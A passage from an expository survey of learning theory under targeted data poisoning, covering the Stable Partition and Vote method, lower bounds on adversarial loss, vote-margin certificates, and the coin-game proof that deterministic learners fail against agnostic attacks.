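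The smallest-positive learner, by contrast, does learn the class from clean data. It errs only when the test point is smaller than every positive example in the sample and is itself positive. The test point and the 7,000 examples come from the same distribution, so the chance that the test point is the smallest positive among all 7,001 is at most 1/7,001. This holds for every realizable distribution, uniform or not. Only the adversary exposes the learner's weakness. (The voting learner in the next section keeps its adversarial loss low on all these tasks.)

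A real distribution does not change with the sample size, so Chornomaz and colleagues also consider a distribution that stays fixed while the sample grows. Their lower bound on excess loss in the agnostic setting still holds. At each sample size, any learner does badly on at least one of the finitely many hard distributions in their proof, so it must do badly on the same one at infinitely many sample sizes. Fixing the distribution does not help the constant learner either, since its loss is 1 at every sample size if all labels are 1.

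Results can differ just as widely between distributions for a learner that uses its data well. One such learner picks the halfspace in three dimensions that makes the fewest training errors. Suppose an adversary can replace 0.1% of a large sample. If the points are spread evenly over a sphere, a theorem of Gao and colleagues guarantees that the learner still predicts correctly on about 99% of them. On the two circles described earlier, its adversarial loss against the same adversary is near 1.

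Requiring success on every distribution also rules out learners that are robust but inaccurate. Blum and colleagues prove a strong form of this for their adversary, which adds correctly labelled examples. If a deterministic learner's loss under this attack goes to zero as the sample grows, however slowly, for every true function in the class and every distribution of points, then that loss must fall at least as fast as a constant times 1/n. The learner's loss on clean data must fall at least that fast too. Many standard learners are slower by a logarithmic factor even on clean data.

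## Splitting the sample into parts and taking a vote

A single false example can ruin the smallest-positive learner because it can set the cutoff on its own. If we instead divide the sample into seven parts, train a copy of the learner on each, and take a majority vote, a false example affects only one of the seven votes. Hanneke and colleagues developed this idea into Stable Partition and Vote, which turns any learner accurate on small samples into one that withstands targeted poisoning. In the realizable setting, the method's adversarial loss is within a constant factor of the best possible.

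### The method

Stable Partition and Vote needs a base learner, a budget η and a sample of n ≥ 1/η examples. It has three steps:

1. Cut the sample into about 7ηn consecutive parts of equal size, which is seven parts for every example the adversary can replace. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples.
2. Train the base learner separately on each part.
3. To label a point, let each of the trained functions vote, and output the majority label.

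With 7,000 examples and one replacement, there are seven parts of 1,000 examples. With ten replacements, there are 70 parts of 100.

Splitting the sample into more parts raises the clean loss ε, because each voter trains on less data and errs more often. Using fewer parts makes the prediction less stable, which raises λ, because the adversary can affect a larger share of the voters. With 2k parts or fewer, k replacements can affect at least half of the voters, so the vote gives no protection.

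The voting method of Gao and colleagues splits the sample into √(kn) parts. With n = 1,000,000 examples and k = 100 replacements, that makes 10,000 parts of 100 examples, whereas Stable Partition and Vote makes 700 parts of about 1,430. The adversary can then reach 14% of the voters instead of 1%, but this does little harm if most of the other voters are right, and each voter has 14 times as much data. If the adversary controls a fixed fraction η of the sample, each part in the older method has 1/√η examples, and the voters' loss is of order d√η. In Stable Partition and Vote, each part has 1/(7η) examples, and the loss is of order dη, which is much smaller when η is small.

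For a fixed η, the size of each part does not depend on n. Doubling the sample doubles the number of voters without making any of them more accurate, so the guarantee does not improve with more data.

### Proof of the guarantee

Let m be 1/(7η) rounded down, so that every part has at least m examples, and let ε_m be the base learner's clean loss when trained on m examples. Before the attack, each voter errs on a random test point with probability at most ε_m, so the average fraction of wrong voters is also at most ε_m.

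By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a reaches c with probability at most a/c. The probability that a sixth or more of the voters are wrong is therefore at most 6ε_m.

Now the adversary replaces up to ηn examples. Each lies in one part, so the adversary reaches at most ηn of the 7ηn parts. Rounding can raise this fraction slightly above a seventh, but never above a sixth. Suppose the adversary fully controls the votes of those parts. If fewer than a sixth of the voters were wrong before, fewer than a third are wrong now, and the majority is still right. This holds for every permitted replacement at once, so

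adversarial loss ≤ 6ε_m

(Hanneke and colleagues round the part size up instead of down, but parts of that size do not always fit into the sample. Rounding down leads to the same final bound.)

When fewer than a sixth of the voters are wrong, the prediction is correct and cannot be changed, so the clean loss and the change probability of the vote are each at most 6ε_m as well. The base learner only has to be accurate when trained on m examples; it does not have to be stable. With noisy labels, however, the factor of 6 also multiplies the error that no learner can avoid.

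The argument uses Markov's inequality rather than a sharper bound because the voters' mistakes may not cancel out, even though they train on separate data. They all face the same test point, and if it is hard, most of them may get it wrong together, in which case adding voters does not help.

### A base learner for every class

To turn this into a bound for a whole hypothesis class, we need a base learner with low average loss on every realizable distribution. Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth as the base learner.

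The algorithm builds a graph from the m training points and the test point. Each node is a labelling of these m + 1 points by some function in the class, and an edge connects two labellings that differ at exactly one point. The algorithm gives every edge a direction before seeing the labels. If functions in the class that fit the training labels disagree on the test point, the true labelling must be one of the two ends of a single edge. The algorithm then predicts the test point's label from the labelling that edge points to.

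For thresholds, the labellings form a chain, because moving the cutoff past one point changes one label. If every arrow points towards the labelling with more zeros, the algorithm predicts 0 whenever both labels are consistent with the other labelled points, so it is the smallest-positive learner.

The algorithm errs exactly when the arrow leaves the true labelling. Each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the test point, so if at most d arrows leave each labelling, the average loss is at most d/(m + 1). Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that the arrows can be directed this way for every class of VC dimension d.

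Since m + 1 is greater than 1/(7η), the base learner's loss is at most 7ηd. Multiplying by 6 gives the bound of Hanneke and colleagues for the realizable setting:

adversarial loss ≤ 42ηd

The constant in the bound 42ηd was not optimized. The vote needs only a right majority, so the proof can allow more than a third of the voters to be wrong. With four parts for each example the adversary may replace, the adversary can affect at most a quarter of the voters, and the vote is right if fewer than another quarter were wrong before. The base learner's loss is at most 4ηd, and Markov's inequality adds a factor of 4, so the bound improves to 16ηd. Either bound is useful only if the budget η is small. With d = 10, 42ηd is below 1 only if η is below about 0.24%.

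The loss of d/(m + 1) is an average over samples, and the algorithm can do much worse on an unlucky sample. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) showed that for many common classes, some valid choices of arrows lead to an error of order d/(mδ) with probability δ. In the paper's simplest example, roughly one sample in m produces a function that errs on a constant fraction of all points. A vote can tolerate such a base learner, because an unlucky part of the sample affects only one vote.

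### Seven smallest-positive learners

Suppose seven copies of the smallest-positive learner, each trained on 1,000 examples, vote on the threshold task from the previous section. We can calculate what happens when the true cutoff is 0.5 and one training example is replaced.

The seven cutoffs, sorted from lowest to highest, are C₁ to C₇. On clean data, they are all at least 0.5. The vote predicts 1 at a point if at least four cutoffs are at or below that point, so the vote's cutoff is C₄.

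The distance from 0.5 to each voter's cutoff is very nearly exponentially distributed, with an average of about 1/1,000. For seven independent exponential distances with average μ, the smallest is μ/7 on average, the gap to the next is μ/6, then μ/5, and so on up to μ for the last gap. The clean loss is the average distance from 0.5 to C₄:

ε ≈ (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00076

Now suppose that the adversary fully controls the part it touches. It can move one cutoff anywhere, which lowers the vote's cutoff to C₃ at most, or raises it to C₅ at most. The changeable points lie between these two:

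λ ≤ (1/4 + 1/3) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00058

The adversary can cause an error only between 0.5 and C₅, so

adversarial loss ≤ (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0011

The exact identity gives the same result. Points between C₃ and C₄ are both wrong and changeable, and their average share is 0.00025, so the total is 0.00076 + 0.00058 − 0.00025 ≈ 0.0011. The true adversarial loss is slightly lower, because removing a part's smallest positive example raises its cutoff only to the next positive example.

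The clean loss is about five times that of a single learner trained on all 7,000 examples, but the change probability falls from about one half to less than one in 1,700. The next table compares the two learners on all four tasks from the previous section.

| True labels | One learner: clean loss | One learner: adversarial loss | Seven voters: clean loss | Seven voters: adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
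| All 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | at most 0.0011 |
| 1 from 0.5 upward | 0.0001 | 0.5003 | 0.0008 | at most 0.0011 |
| 1 from 0.99 upward | 0.0001 | 0.9903 | 0.0008 | at most 0.0011 |
| All 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When all labels are 0, a planted positive example makes one voter predict 1, and the other six still predict 0. The theorem guarantees an adversarial loss of at most 0.006 on every distribution realizable by thresholds, including these tasks. This bound is about five times the actual loss here.

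### Choosing the number of parts

The effect of part size is easier to see when the adversary can replace ten of the 7,000 examples. The table below shows this case for the same task with a cutoff of 0.5. The calculation is the same, except that the adversary now controls ten parts.

| Parts | Examples per part | Clean loss | Change probability | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 0.08% | about 50% | about 50% |
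| 25 | 280 | 0.25% | at most 0.78% | at most 0.82% |
| 35 | 200 | 0.35% | at most 0.65% | at most 0.77% |
| 125 | 56 | 1.2% | at most 0.57% | at most 1.5% |

With seven parts, the adversary can put a positive example in four of them and win the vote at any point below the cutoff. Beyond 20 parts, the change probability falls slowly while the clean loss keeps rising. The lowest adversarial loss in the table is at 35 parts, or 3.5 parts per replacement. The 70 parts that Stable Partition and Vote prescribes give an adversarial loss of about 1%, and the theorem guarantees at most 6%.

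The method therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the budget. Seven parts protect against one replacement but are useless against ten. Overestimating the budget is a milder mistake, since it only raises the clean loss.

### Why every learner loses at least order ηd

To prove the lower limit of order ηd, Hanneke and colleagues use the kind of rare points described in the previous section.

The construction uses d ≥ 2 points that the class can label in every possible way. The distribution gives d − 1 of them probability η/2 each and the remaining point the rest. Fair coin flips determine the true labels. Whatever the outcome, some function in the class fits it, so the distribution is realizable.

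We call a case hard if the test point is rare and the sample contains at most ηn copies of it. The test point is rare with probability (d − 1)η/2. A rare point has ηn/2 copies in the sample on average, so by Markov's inequality it has more than ηn copies at most half the time. Hard cases therefore have total probability at least (d − 1)η/4.

In a hard case, the adversary can label all the copies 0 or label them all 1. It can produce both of these altered samples whatever the true label is, and neither contains any information about that label. For a deterministic learner, there are two possibilities:

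- The learner follows the labels and predicts differently on the two samples. Its prediction is then changeable, and the adversary chooses the sample that leads to the wrong answer.
- The learner makes the same prediction on both. That prediction does not depend on the true label, so it is wrong with probability 1/2.

The learner therefore gives up either stability or accuracy, and fails on at least half of the hard cases. Its adversarial loss, averaged over the coin flips, is at least (d − 1)η/8 ≥ ηd/16, so at least one choice of labels gives a loss at least this large.

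Random bits that the adversary cannot see do not help. The adversary can simply label all copies 0 every time, and the learner still has to guess. Hanneke and colleagues use a looser step for randomised learners and arrive at ηd/32, with a cap of 1/100 for large budgets. (Their theorem, as printed, names one distribution that is bad for every learner. That cannot be right, because a learner that always outputs the true function of that distribution never errs. In the proof, the bad labels depend on the learner.)

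If d = 1, the argument needs two functions that agree on one point and disagree on another, which serves as the rare point. Some classes have no such pair. For example, if a class consists of a function and its exact opposite, every genuine example shows which of them is true, so a learner that follows the majority of its examples never errs as long as η is below 1/2.

Together, the two bounds show that the best achievable adversarial loss is of order ηd. A deterministic learner achieves the upper bound even if the adversary knows everything about it, and the lower bound holds even for learners with secret random bits. Secret randomness can therefore improve the loss by at most a constant factor in the realizable setting. The published constants, 42 and 1/32, differ by a factor of 1,344, which the tighter calculations above reduce to 256. Hanneke and colleagues leave the exact constant as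 an open problem.

### Robustness and the need for data

The part sizes suggest more generally that tasks requiring more data allow less robustness. If each voter needs m clean examples to be accurate, a sample of N examples can supply N/m voters, and the adversary can defeat the vote by replacing about N/(2m) examples.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that no other method can do much better. If even the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict a given point accurately, they conjectured, then no learner with N examples can tolerate more than order N/m altered ones. They proved this for several kinds of task, including one where each class is a round Gaussian cloud. The bounds in terms of VC dimension fit the same pattern. A hypothesis class of VC dimension d requires order d examples for moderate accuracy, and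 ηd reaches a constant when the adversary can alter order N/d of the N examples.

The supporting argument compares two distributions, U and V, that call for different predictions at some point. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Telling U from V takes order 1/δ clean examples, so a learner needs many when δ is small. A small δ also helps an adversary, who can make a sample from U look exactly like a sample from V by changing a fraction δ of it on average.

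The conjecture has to exclude the constant learner, which tolerates any number of altered examples at points whose true label is 0. For their simplest tasks, Wang and colleagues do this by requiring that swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps the probabilities of predicting them. Davies and Gather excluded constant estimates with the same kind of condition.

### Certificates from the vote margin

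Voting also provides a certificate for each prediction at almost no extra cost. Suppose that a voters choose the predicted label and b voters choose the other one. A replacement affects one part, so it can move at most one vote from the predicted label to its rival. After r replacements, the predicted label still has at least a − r votes, and the other has at most b + r. The prediction therefore survives if

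r < (a − b)/2

and the certificate is the largest whole number r that satisfies this. With seven voters, a unanimous vote has a certificate of 3, a 6–1 vote has 2, a 5–2 vote has 1, and a 4–3 vote has 0.

Hanneke and colleagues give the certificate as (a − b)/2 − 1 replacements, which is always safe but can be one lower than necessary when the margin is odd. (Their printed formula for b counts cases where yᵢ ≠ y, but it should count voters with hᵢ(x) ≠ y.) With more than two labels, b is the number of votes for the label with the second most votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) derives a certificate of this form for any number of labels, including a rule for ties.

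On the threshold task with a cutoff of 0.5, all seven voters agree on every point outside the range from C₁ to C₇. That range covers about 0.25% of points, so about 99.75% of predictions have a certificate of 3. Some of these predictions are wrong, because all seven voters predict 0 between 0.5 and C₁, where the true label is 1. About one point in 7,000 falls there.

The margin certificate assumes that altering one example is enough to change a vote, which is sometimes far too pessimistic. Suppose an adversary can only flip labels. To change a vote at 0.4, it needs to relabel only one example below 0.4 as positive in that voter's part. Four flips therefore change the prediction, and the certificate of 3 is exact. To change a vote at 0.6, it must relabel every positive example between 0.5 and 0.6 in that voter's part. Each part has about 100 of these, so changing four votes takes close to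 400 flips, but the certificate is still 3.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compute larger certificates. It determines how many label flips are needed to switch each model's vote to each other label, then finds the smallest total number of flips that changes the outcome. With two labels, this means adding up the flips for the models that need the fewest. These certificates weaken the case for using very many parts. On one image task, the median number of flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts certified this way than with 1,000 parts certified by the margin alone.

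All these certificates require the parts to be separate at every stage of training. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies voting over parts to *programming by example*, in which software infers a program from sample inputs and outputs. If the system collected the building blocks for its programs from all the examples before splitting the examples into parts, one corrupted example could affect several voters, and the certificate would no longer hold. Voters can safely share anything the adversary cannot alter. Against an adversary who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi let every voter use all the training points without their labels, plus the labels of its own part.

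Consecutive parts also fail against an adversary who can reorder the sample. Levine and Feizi therefore assign examples to parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from the example's content. For images, they add up the pixel values. Reordering then has no effect, but a replacement can change two parts, since it removes an example from one part and may add the new example to another. Identical examples would all go to the same part, so Gao and colleagues number the copies and hash each example together with its number.

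### Returning a function from the class

The majority vote of several functions from a hypothesis class may lie outside the class. A majority vote of thresholds is another threshold, but a majority vote of three halfspaces in the plane usually has a broken line as its boundary. A lender might prefer a single halfspace, which is easier to interpret and faster to apply than a vote of hundreds of them. Learners that always output a function from the class are called proper.

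Hanneke and colleagues made the vote proper by replacing it with a function from the class that agrees with it wherever the majority is large enough. The size of the majority needed depends on the class's projection number. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) defines this number as the smallest ℓ ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of voters from the class, some function in the class agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than 1/ℓ of the voters dissent.

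For halfspaces, the property follows from Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. A halfspace in a class of VC dimension d has d parameters, and requiring it to give a certain label to a certain point restricts those parameters to a convex set. So if no halfspace matches the majority on some finite set of points, then none matches it on some d + 1 or fewer of them. Each voter is itself a halfspace and must dissent on at least one of these points, so at least 1/(d + 1) of the voters dissent on one of them. Therefore, if fewer than 1/(d + 1) of the voters dissent on each point, every finite set of points has a halfspace that matches the majority on it.

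The proper method uses about 5dηn parts and trains a support vector machine on each, with a clean loss of at most d/(m + 1) on m examples. The proof then follows the same steps as before:

- Each part has about 1/(5dη) examples, so a voter's loss is at most 5ηd².
- By Markov's inequality, at least 1/(4d) of the voters are wrong with probability at most 4d · 5ηd² = 20ηd³.
- The adversary reaches at most another 1/(4d) of the voters.
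- Otherwise, fewer than 1/(2d) of the voters are wrong after the attack, so the majority is right and the chosen halfspace agrees with it.

The adversarial loss is therefore at most 20ηd³. (Hanneke and colleagues quote a projection number of d for halfspaces, but on a line, where d = 2, the votes of "x ≥ 0", "x < 1" and "x ≥ 100" produce the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, which no halfspace matches. The value must therefore be at least 3 there. Their bound is unaffected, because 1/(2d) is never larger than 1/(d + 1).)

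For halfspaces in the plane, d is 3, and the guarantee is 540η, compared with 126η for the ordinary vote. On clean data, restricting a learner to the class makes much less difference. Bousquet and colleagues note that for two labels the restriction increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor, and they prove that for halfspaces the support vector machine needs only the optimal order of examples. Under poisoning, the only known lower bound for proper learners of halfspaces is the general one of order ηd, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the factor of d³ is necessary.

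## Predicting a biased coin: the limit on deterministic learners

Stable Partition and Vote withstands an attack because nearly all of its voters are right before it begins. They may not be when labels are noisy. Suppose all the lender's borrowers have the same credit score, and each repays with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. Any prediction is wrong half the time, so the voters have no right answer to agree on. Hanneke and colleagues used such coins to prove that no deterministic learner can keep its excess loss small on every distribution when it is attacked.

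### The coin game

Any hypothesis class with at least two functions has a point x on which two of them disagree. If the distribution puts all its probability on x, only the label varies, like a coin that shows 1 with some probability p, called its bias. Picking a distribution in the poisoning game then means picking p. The sample consists of n tosses of this coin, and one more toss gives the target label y.

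A learner given p would always predict the likelier side and err with probability OPT = min(p, 1 − p). With a large clean sample, a learner can come close to OPT by counting the ones.

### Majority vote on a fair coin

Let n = 10,000 and the budget be 1%, or 100 tosses. The learner predicts 1 if at least half of the tosses it sees are ones.

If the coin is fair, the number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The adversary can change the prediction whenever the count lies between 4,900 and 5,099. This range covers about two standard deviations on each side of the average, so λ is about 0.95.

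The clean loss is 0.5, as it is for every learner on a fair coin, because the next toss is independent of the sample. For the same reason, half of the changeable predictions are wrong before the attack. The identity for deterministic learners therefore gives

adversarial loss ≈ 0.500 + 0.954 − 0.477 ≈ 0.98

The always-zero learner has λ = 0 and an adversarial loss of only 0.5 on this coin. At p = 1, however, the sample is all ones, and 9,900 of them remain after the attack, so majority vote never errs, while the always-zero learner always does. The table compares the two learners at several biases.

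| Bias p | OPT | Majority vote: change probability | Majority vote: adversarial loss | Always zero: adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Majority vote is fragile only at biases within about 0.02 of 1/2. On clean data, a learner's choice of label at these biases hardly affects its error, since either label is wrong about half the time. The adversary raises the error because it sees each toss first and then steers the prediction toward the other label.

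The problem gets worse with more data, because the budget grows in proportion to n while the random variation in the count grows only in proportion to √n. With a 1% budget and a fair coin, λ is about 0.16 for 100 tosses, 0.47 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 10,000.

Requiring a larger majority changes the coin bias at which the learner is vulnerable but does not remove the vulnerability. If the learner predicts 1 only when at least 60% of the tosses are ones, its adversarial loss is about 0.98 at p = 0.6. OPT is 0.4 there, so the excess loss is 0.58, compared with 0.48 for majority vote on a fair coin.

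Voting over parts is even less stable than counting all the tosses. Suppose we cut the sample into 666 parts of 15 tosses, which is close to what Stable Partition and Vote prescribes. On a fair coin, about 130 parts split 8 to 7 in favour of 1, and about 130 in favour of 0. Changing one toss can reverse the vote of any of these parts, so the adversary can reverse 100 votes. The number of votes for 1 has a standard deviation of only 13, so λ is practically 1.

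### Why every deterministic learner has a weak bias

In the coin game, a deterministic learner is a rule that assigns a prediction of 0 or 1 to every sequence of n tosses. Let α(p) be the probability that it predicts 1 after a clean sample from a coin with bias p.

If the learner predicts 1 when every toss is 0, the adversary picks p = 0, changes nothing and always wins. Similarly, if the learner predicts 0 when every toss is 1, the adversary picks p = 1. Every constant learner fails in one of these two ways, although its λ is 0 at every bias.

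For every other deterministic learner, α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Each sequence with j ones has probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and α(p) is the sum of these probabilities over the sequences on which the learner predicts 1. So α is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous, which means that α(q) = 1/2 for some bias q between 0 and 1. For majority vote, q is very close to 1/2.

At this bias, the sequences that lead to a prediction of 1 have total probability 1/2, and so do those that lead to 0. If y = 0, the adversary wants to reach a sequence of the first kind, and if y = 1, one of the second. A general property of independent draws, known as concentration of measure, ensures that both are usually close. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that for any set A of sequences of n independent draws,

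Pr[ reaching A takes at least k changes ] ≤ e^(−k²/n) / Pr(A)

With Pr(A) = 1/2 and k = √(n ln 2n), the right-hand side is 1/n. For 10,000 tosses, k is about 315, so an adversary that can change 315 tosses, or 3.15% of the sample, can force either prediction on all but at most one sample in 10,000. With k changes allowed, the adversarial loss at bias q is at least 1 − 1/n, and λ is at least 1 − 2/n. Therefore, no deterministic learner that is right on both all-zero and all-one data is stable at every bias.

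Such an inequality is plausible because altering one toss changes the number of changes needed to bring a random sequence into A by at most 1. A quantity that depends on n independent tosses in this way usually varies by only about √n. Since this number is 0 half the time, it is rarely more than a few times √n.

Talagrand's proof adds one draw at a time and shows that the average of e^(t · distance to A) is at most e^(t²n/4) / Pr(A) for every t > 0. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a distance of k or more by e^(t²n/4 − tk) / Pr(A), and setting t = 2k/n gives the result.

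The inequality holds whatever the shape of A, so the argument covers every deterministic rule. A sharper version of the inequality lowers the figure of 315 to 274, and for majority vote on a fair coin the true figure is about 186. Some rules are far easier to attack, such as copying the first toss, where one change always reverses the prediction.

For 10,000 tosses, the general inequality guarantees little with a budget of 100, even though that budget is enough against majority vote. But √(n ln 2n) grows more slowly than n, so from about 125,000 tosses onward, a budget of 1% of the tosses is enough to defeat every deterministic learner almost every time.

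The fraction of tosses the adversary needs goes to zero as n grows. Gao and colleagues proved that learning remains possible against budgets of this kind when the distribution is realizable. They also defined an agnostic version of the goal, in which the loss under attack must come as close to OPT as desired. The coin game shows that no deterministic learner can achieve this for any class with at least two functions.

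Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) had already used concentration of measure against deterministic learners in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Suppose a learner trained on 10,000 clean examples makes an error on some test point for 1% of training sets. By Talagrand's inequality, replacing 372 examples is enough to cause that error for at least 99.99% of training sets, and the replacements can all have correct labels. In a realizable task, the average loss under such an attack can still be low, because few test points may have even a 1% chance of error before the attack. But predicting a coin involves only one test point, and if the coin is fair, predictions from clean data are wrong half the time.

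### Starting from a more predictable coin

An adversary with changes left over can increase the excess loss further. Suppose q is at most 1/2 (otherwise, swap the two labels). The adversary picks a smaller bias p = q − η′, or p = 0 if q − η′ is negative. It then independently turns each 0 in the sample into a 1 with probability (q − p)/(1 − p). The altered tosses have the same distribution as tosses of a coin with bias q, and the adversary continues as before.

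The shift takes up to about η′n changes on average and, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, at most √((n ln n)/2) more. For a million tosses and a budget of 50,000 changes, the adversary reserves about 2,600 for this variation and 3,800 for reaching the wrong prediction. That leaves about 43,600 for the shift, so η′ is about 0.044. Against majority vote, the adversary can start from a coin with a bias of 0.456 and still win almost every time.

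Since OPT is now at most 1/2 − η′, Hanneke and colleagues obtain

adversarial loss − OPT ≥ 1/2 + η′ − O(1/n)

### At least twice OPT, or close to 1

Hanneke and colleagues mainly present this result as a lower bound of about 2·OPT on the adversarial loss of deterministic learners. Chornomaz and colleagues say it shows that an adversary can drive a deterministic learner's error close to 1 even when η is of order 1/√n.

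The same proof supports both descriptions. At the chosen bias, the adversarial loss is at least 1 − O(1/n), and OPT for a coin is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least about twice OPT. A budget of order 1/√n also suffices if "close to 1" means within a fixed distance of 1. With 2√n changes, the loss is at least 0.96, and with 3√n it is at least 0.999. The logarithm in √(n ln 2n) is needed only to bring the loss within 1/n of 1.

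The proof always produces a loss near 1. Describing the result in terms of 2·OPT can make it sound milder than it is, because a loss of 0.02 is also 2·OPT when OPT is 0.01. If a learner's weak bias is 0.1, a loss near 1 is ten times OPT. The factor is as low as 2 only if the weak bias is near 1/2, as it is for majority vote.

### A guarantee of a constant times OPT

The factor of 2 is useful for judging what deterministic learners can still achieve. Hanneke and colleagues proved that Stable Partition and Vote also works with noisy labels if it has a suitable base learner. They derive one from a lemma by Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*. Its clean loss on m examples is at most C(OPT + d/m), for some constant C and every distribution. Each part of the sample has about 1/(7η) examples, and the vote multiplies the loss by at most 6,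 so

adversarial loss ≤ 6C·OPT + 42Cηd

A simpler approach would treat the noisy labels as additional false examples and use the realizable method with a budget of η + OPT. This would give a bound of about 42d(η + OPT), in which d multiplies OPT as well as η. If d = 10, OPT = 0.5% and η = 0.01%, this bound is about 2.1, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. With the same values, the bound with Long's base learner is 0.072C.

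This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result. No learner can beat OPT on a coin, so the constant C is at least 1, and the bound exceeds 1 whenever OPT is above 1/6. The bound is therefore trivial for a fair coin, where OPT = 1/2. The two results together also limit where the voting learner's weak bias can be. The learner's adversarial loss is near 1 at that bias, so for small η, OPT there must be at least about 1/(6C), which rules out complete failure on highly predictable coins.

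Hanneke and colleagues call a guarantee of this form semi-agnostic because it multiplies OPT by a constant instead of adding a small excess. By the impossibility result, that constant must be at least 2 for deterministic learners. Majority vote essentially achieves a constant of 2 on a single coin, with adversarial loss at most about 2·OPT + 2η at every bias. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which constant is best for general hypothesis classes.

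### What the proof relies on

The adversary picks the bias after seeing the learner's rule, and different rules have different weak biases. Changing the rule as the sample grows doesn't help the learner, because there is a finite set of coins such that every rule fails on at least one of them, as in the lower bound of Chornomaz and colleagues for a fixed distribution. With a budget of 1%, the 101 biases 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 suffice. Every possible q lies within 0.005 of one of them, so for large samples the adversary can use half its budget to shift the coin to q and the rest to cause the wrong prediction.

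The adversary must also know the target label y. If it knew only the description x, it could still change the learner's prediction on a fair coin with probability near 1, but it could not tell which prediction would be wrong, so the loss would stay at 0.5. Whether it is realistic to assume the adversary knows y depends on where the noise comes from. A borrower who plans to default knows the label in advance, but one who might lose a job does not.

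Deterministic prediction rules cannot get below an error of 2η under nasty noise, where the adversary does not know the target, because a single point can carry a lot of probability. The adversary uses two functions that differ only on one point of probability 2η and corrupts half the labels there, so that they look like tosses of a fair coin. A deterministic rule must commit to one label, so it is always wrong on that point if the other function is the target. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that rules with random predictions can reduce the error to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of the points, and that deterministic rules can do about as well when no single point has much probability.

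A similar remedy can work against targeted attacks if the borrowers' descriptions differ. Suppose the last digits of an applicant's account number are unrelated to repayment. The lender could use them to set that applicant's approval threshold, the share of past borrowers who must have repaid, with thresholds spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Changing 1% of the records would then affect only about 10% of decisions, even if borrowers repay half the time. This rule is deterministic, but the impossibility proof still applies to it because the proof uses a case in which every borrower has the same account number.

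Determinism matters because α(q) = 1/2 means that a deterministic learner predicts 1 on half of the samples, weighted by probability, and 0 on the rest. A randomised learner can instead predict 1 with probability close to 1/2 on nearly all samples, so a few hundred changes to a sample make little difference to that probability.

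## Choosing a hypothesis at random, weighted by its training error

A deterministic learner fails on noisy labels because its prediction must switch from 0 to 1 somewhere, and the adversary can pick a distribution at the switching point. A randomised learner can raise its probability of predicting 1 gradually. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that this makes agnostic learning possible under targeted poisoning, a question that Hanneke and colleagues had left open. Their learner's excess loss under attack is of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor, and they proved that no learner can guarantee less than order √(dη).

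### Hidden and visible random bits

Write L_r(S)(x) for the prediction at x when the learner trains on S with random bits r. An adversary who does not see r must choose one altered sample that works well on average over r. The adversarial loss with hidden bits is therefore

average over S ~ Dⁿ and (x, y) ~ D of [ max over S′ of Pr over r ( L_r(S′)(x) ≠ y ) ]

where S′ ranges over the samples within budget. If the adversary sees r, it can choose a different S′ for each r, so the maximum moves inside the average over r. The loss with visible bits is never lower than the loss with hidden bits.

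To define the change probability λ, we need to compare two runs of the same learner. If each run had its own random bits, the predictions could differ even when the samples were identical. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore give both runs the same bits:

λ = average over S ~ Dⁿ and x ~ D_X of [ max over S′ of Pr over r ( L_r(S′)(x) ≠ L_r(S)(x) ) ]

For a deterministic learner, this is the earlier definition.

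The coin game shows how much an adversary can gain from seeing the learner's random bits. Suppose the learner picks one toss from its sample at random and predicts the same result. With a budget of 1%, an adversary who can't see the bits can change the picked toss with probability at most 1%, so λ is 0.01. An adversary who sees the bits knows which toss the learner will pick, so it can win every time by replacing only that one.

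### Checking the two-sided bound

Chornomaz and colleagues state that the two-sided bound still holds with this λ, and call it trivial:

max(ε, λ) ≤ adversarial loss ≤ ε + λ

When the random bits r are hidden, the upper bound always holds. If L_r(S′)(x) is wrong, then either L_r(S)(x) was already wrong or the two predictions differ. The probability of an error after training on S′ is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events, and averaging over samples and test points gives the bound ε + λ.

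The lower half can fail. For example, suppose a learner draws one fair random bit, flips it if the number of 1 labels in its sample is odd, and outputs the result for every x. Changing a single label reverses the prediction whatever the random bit is, so λ = 1. But the prediction is a fair coin toss on every sample, so an adversary who does not see the bit gains nothing by changing a label, and the adversarial loss is 1/2, which is less than λ.

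This is also the worst possible case, since λ is never more than twice the adversarial loss. When two predictions differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

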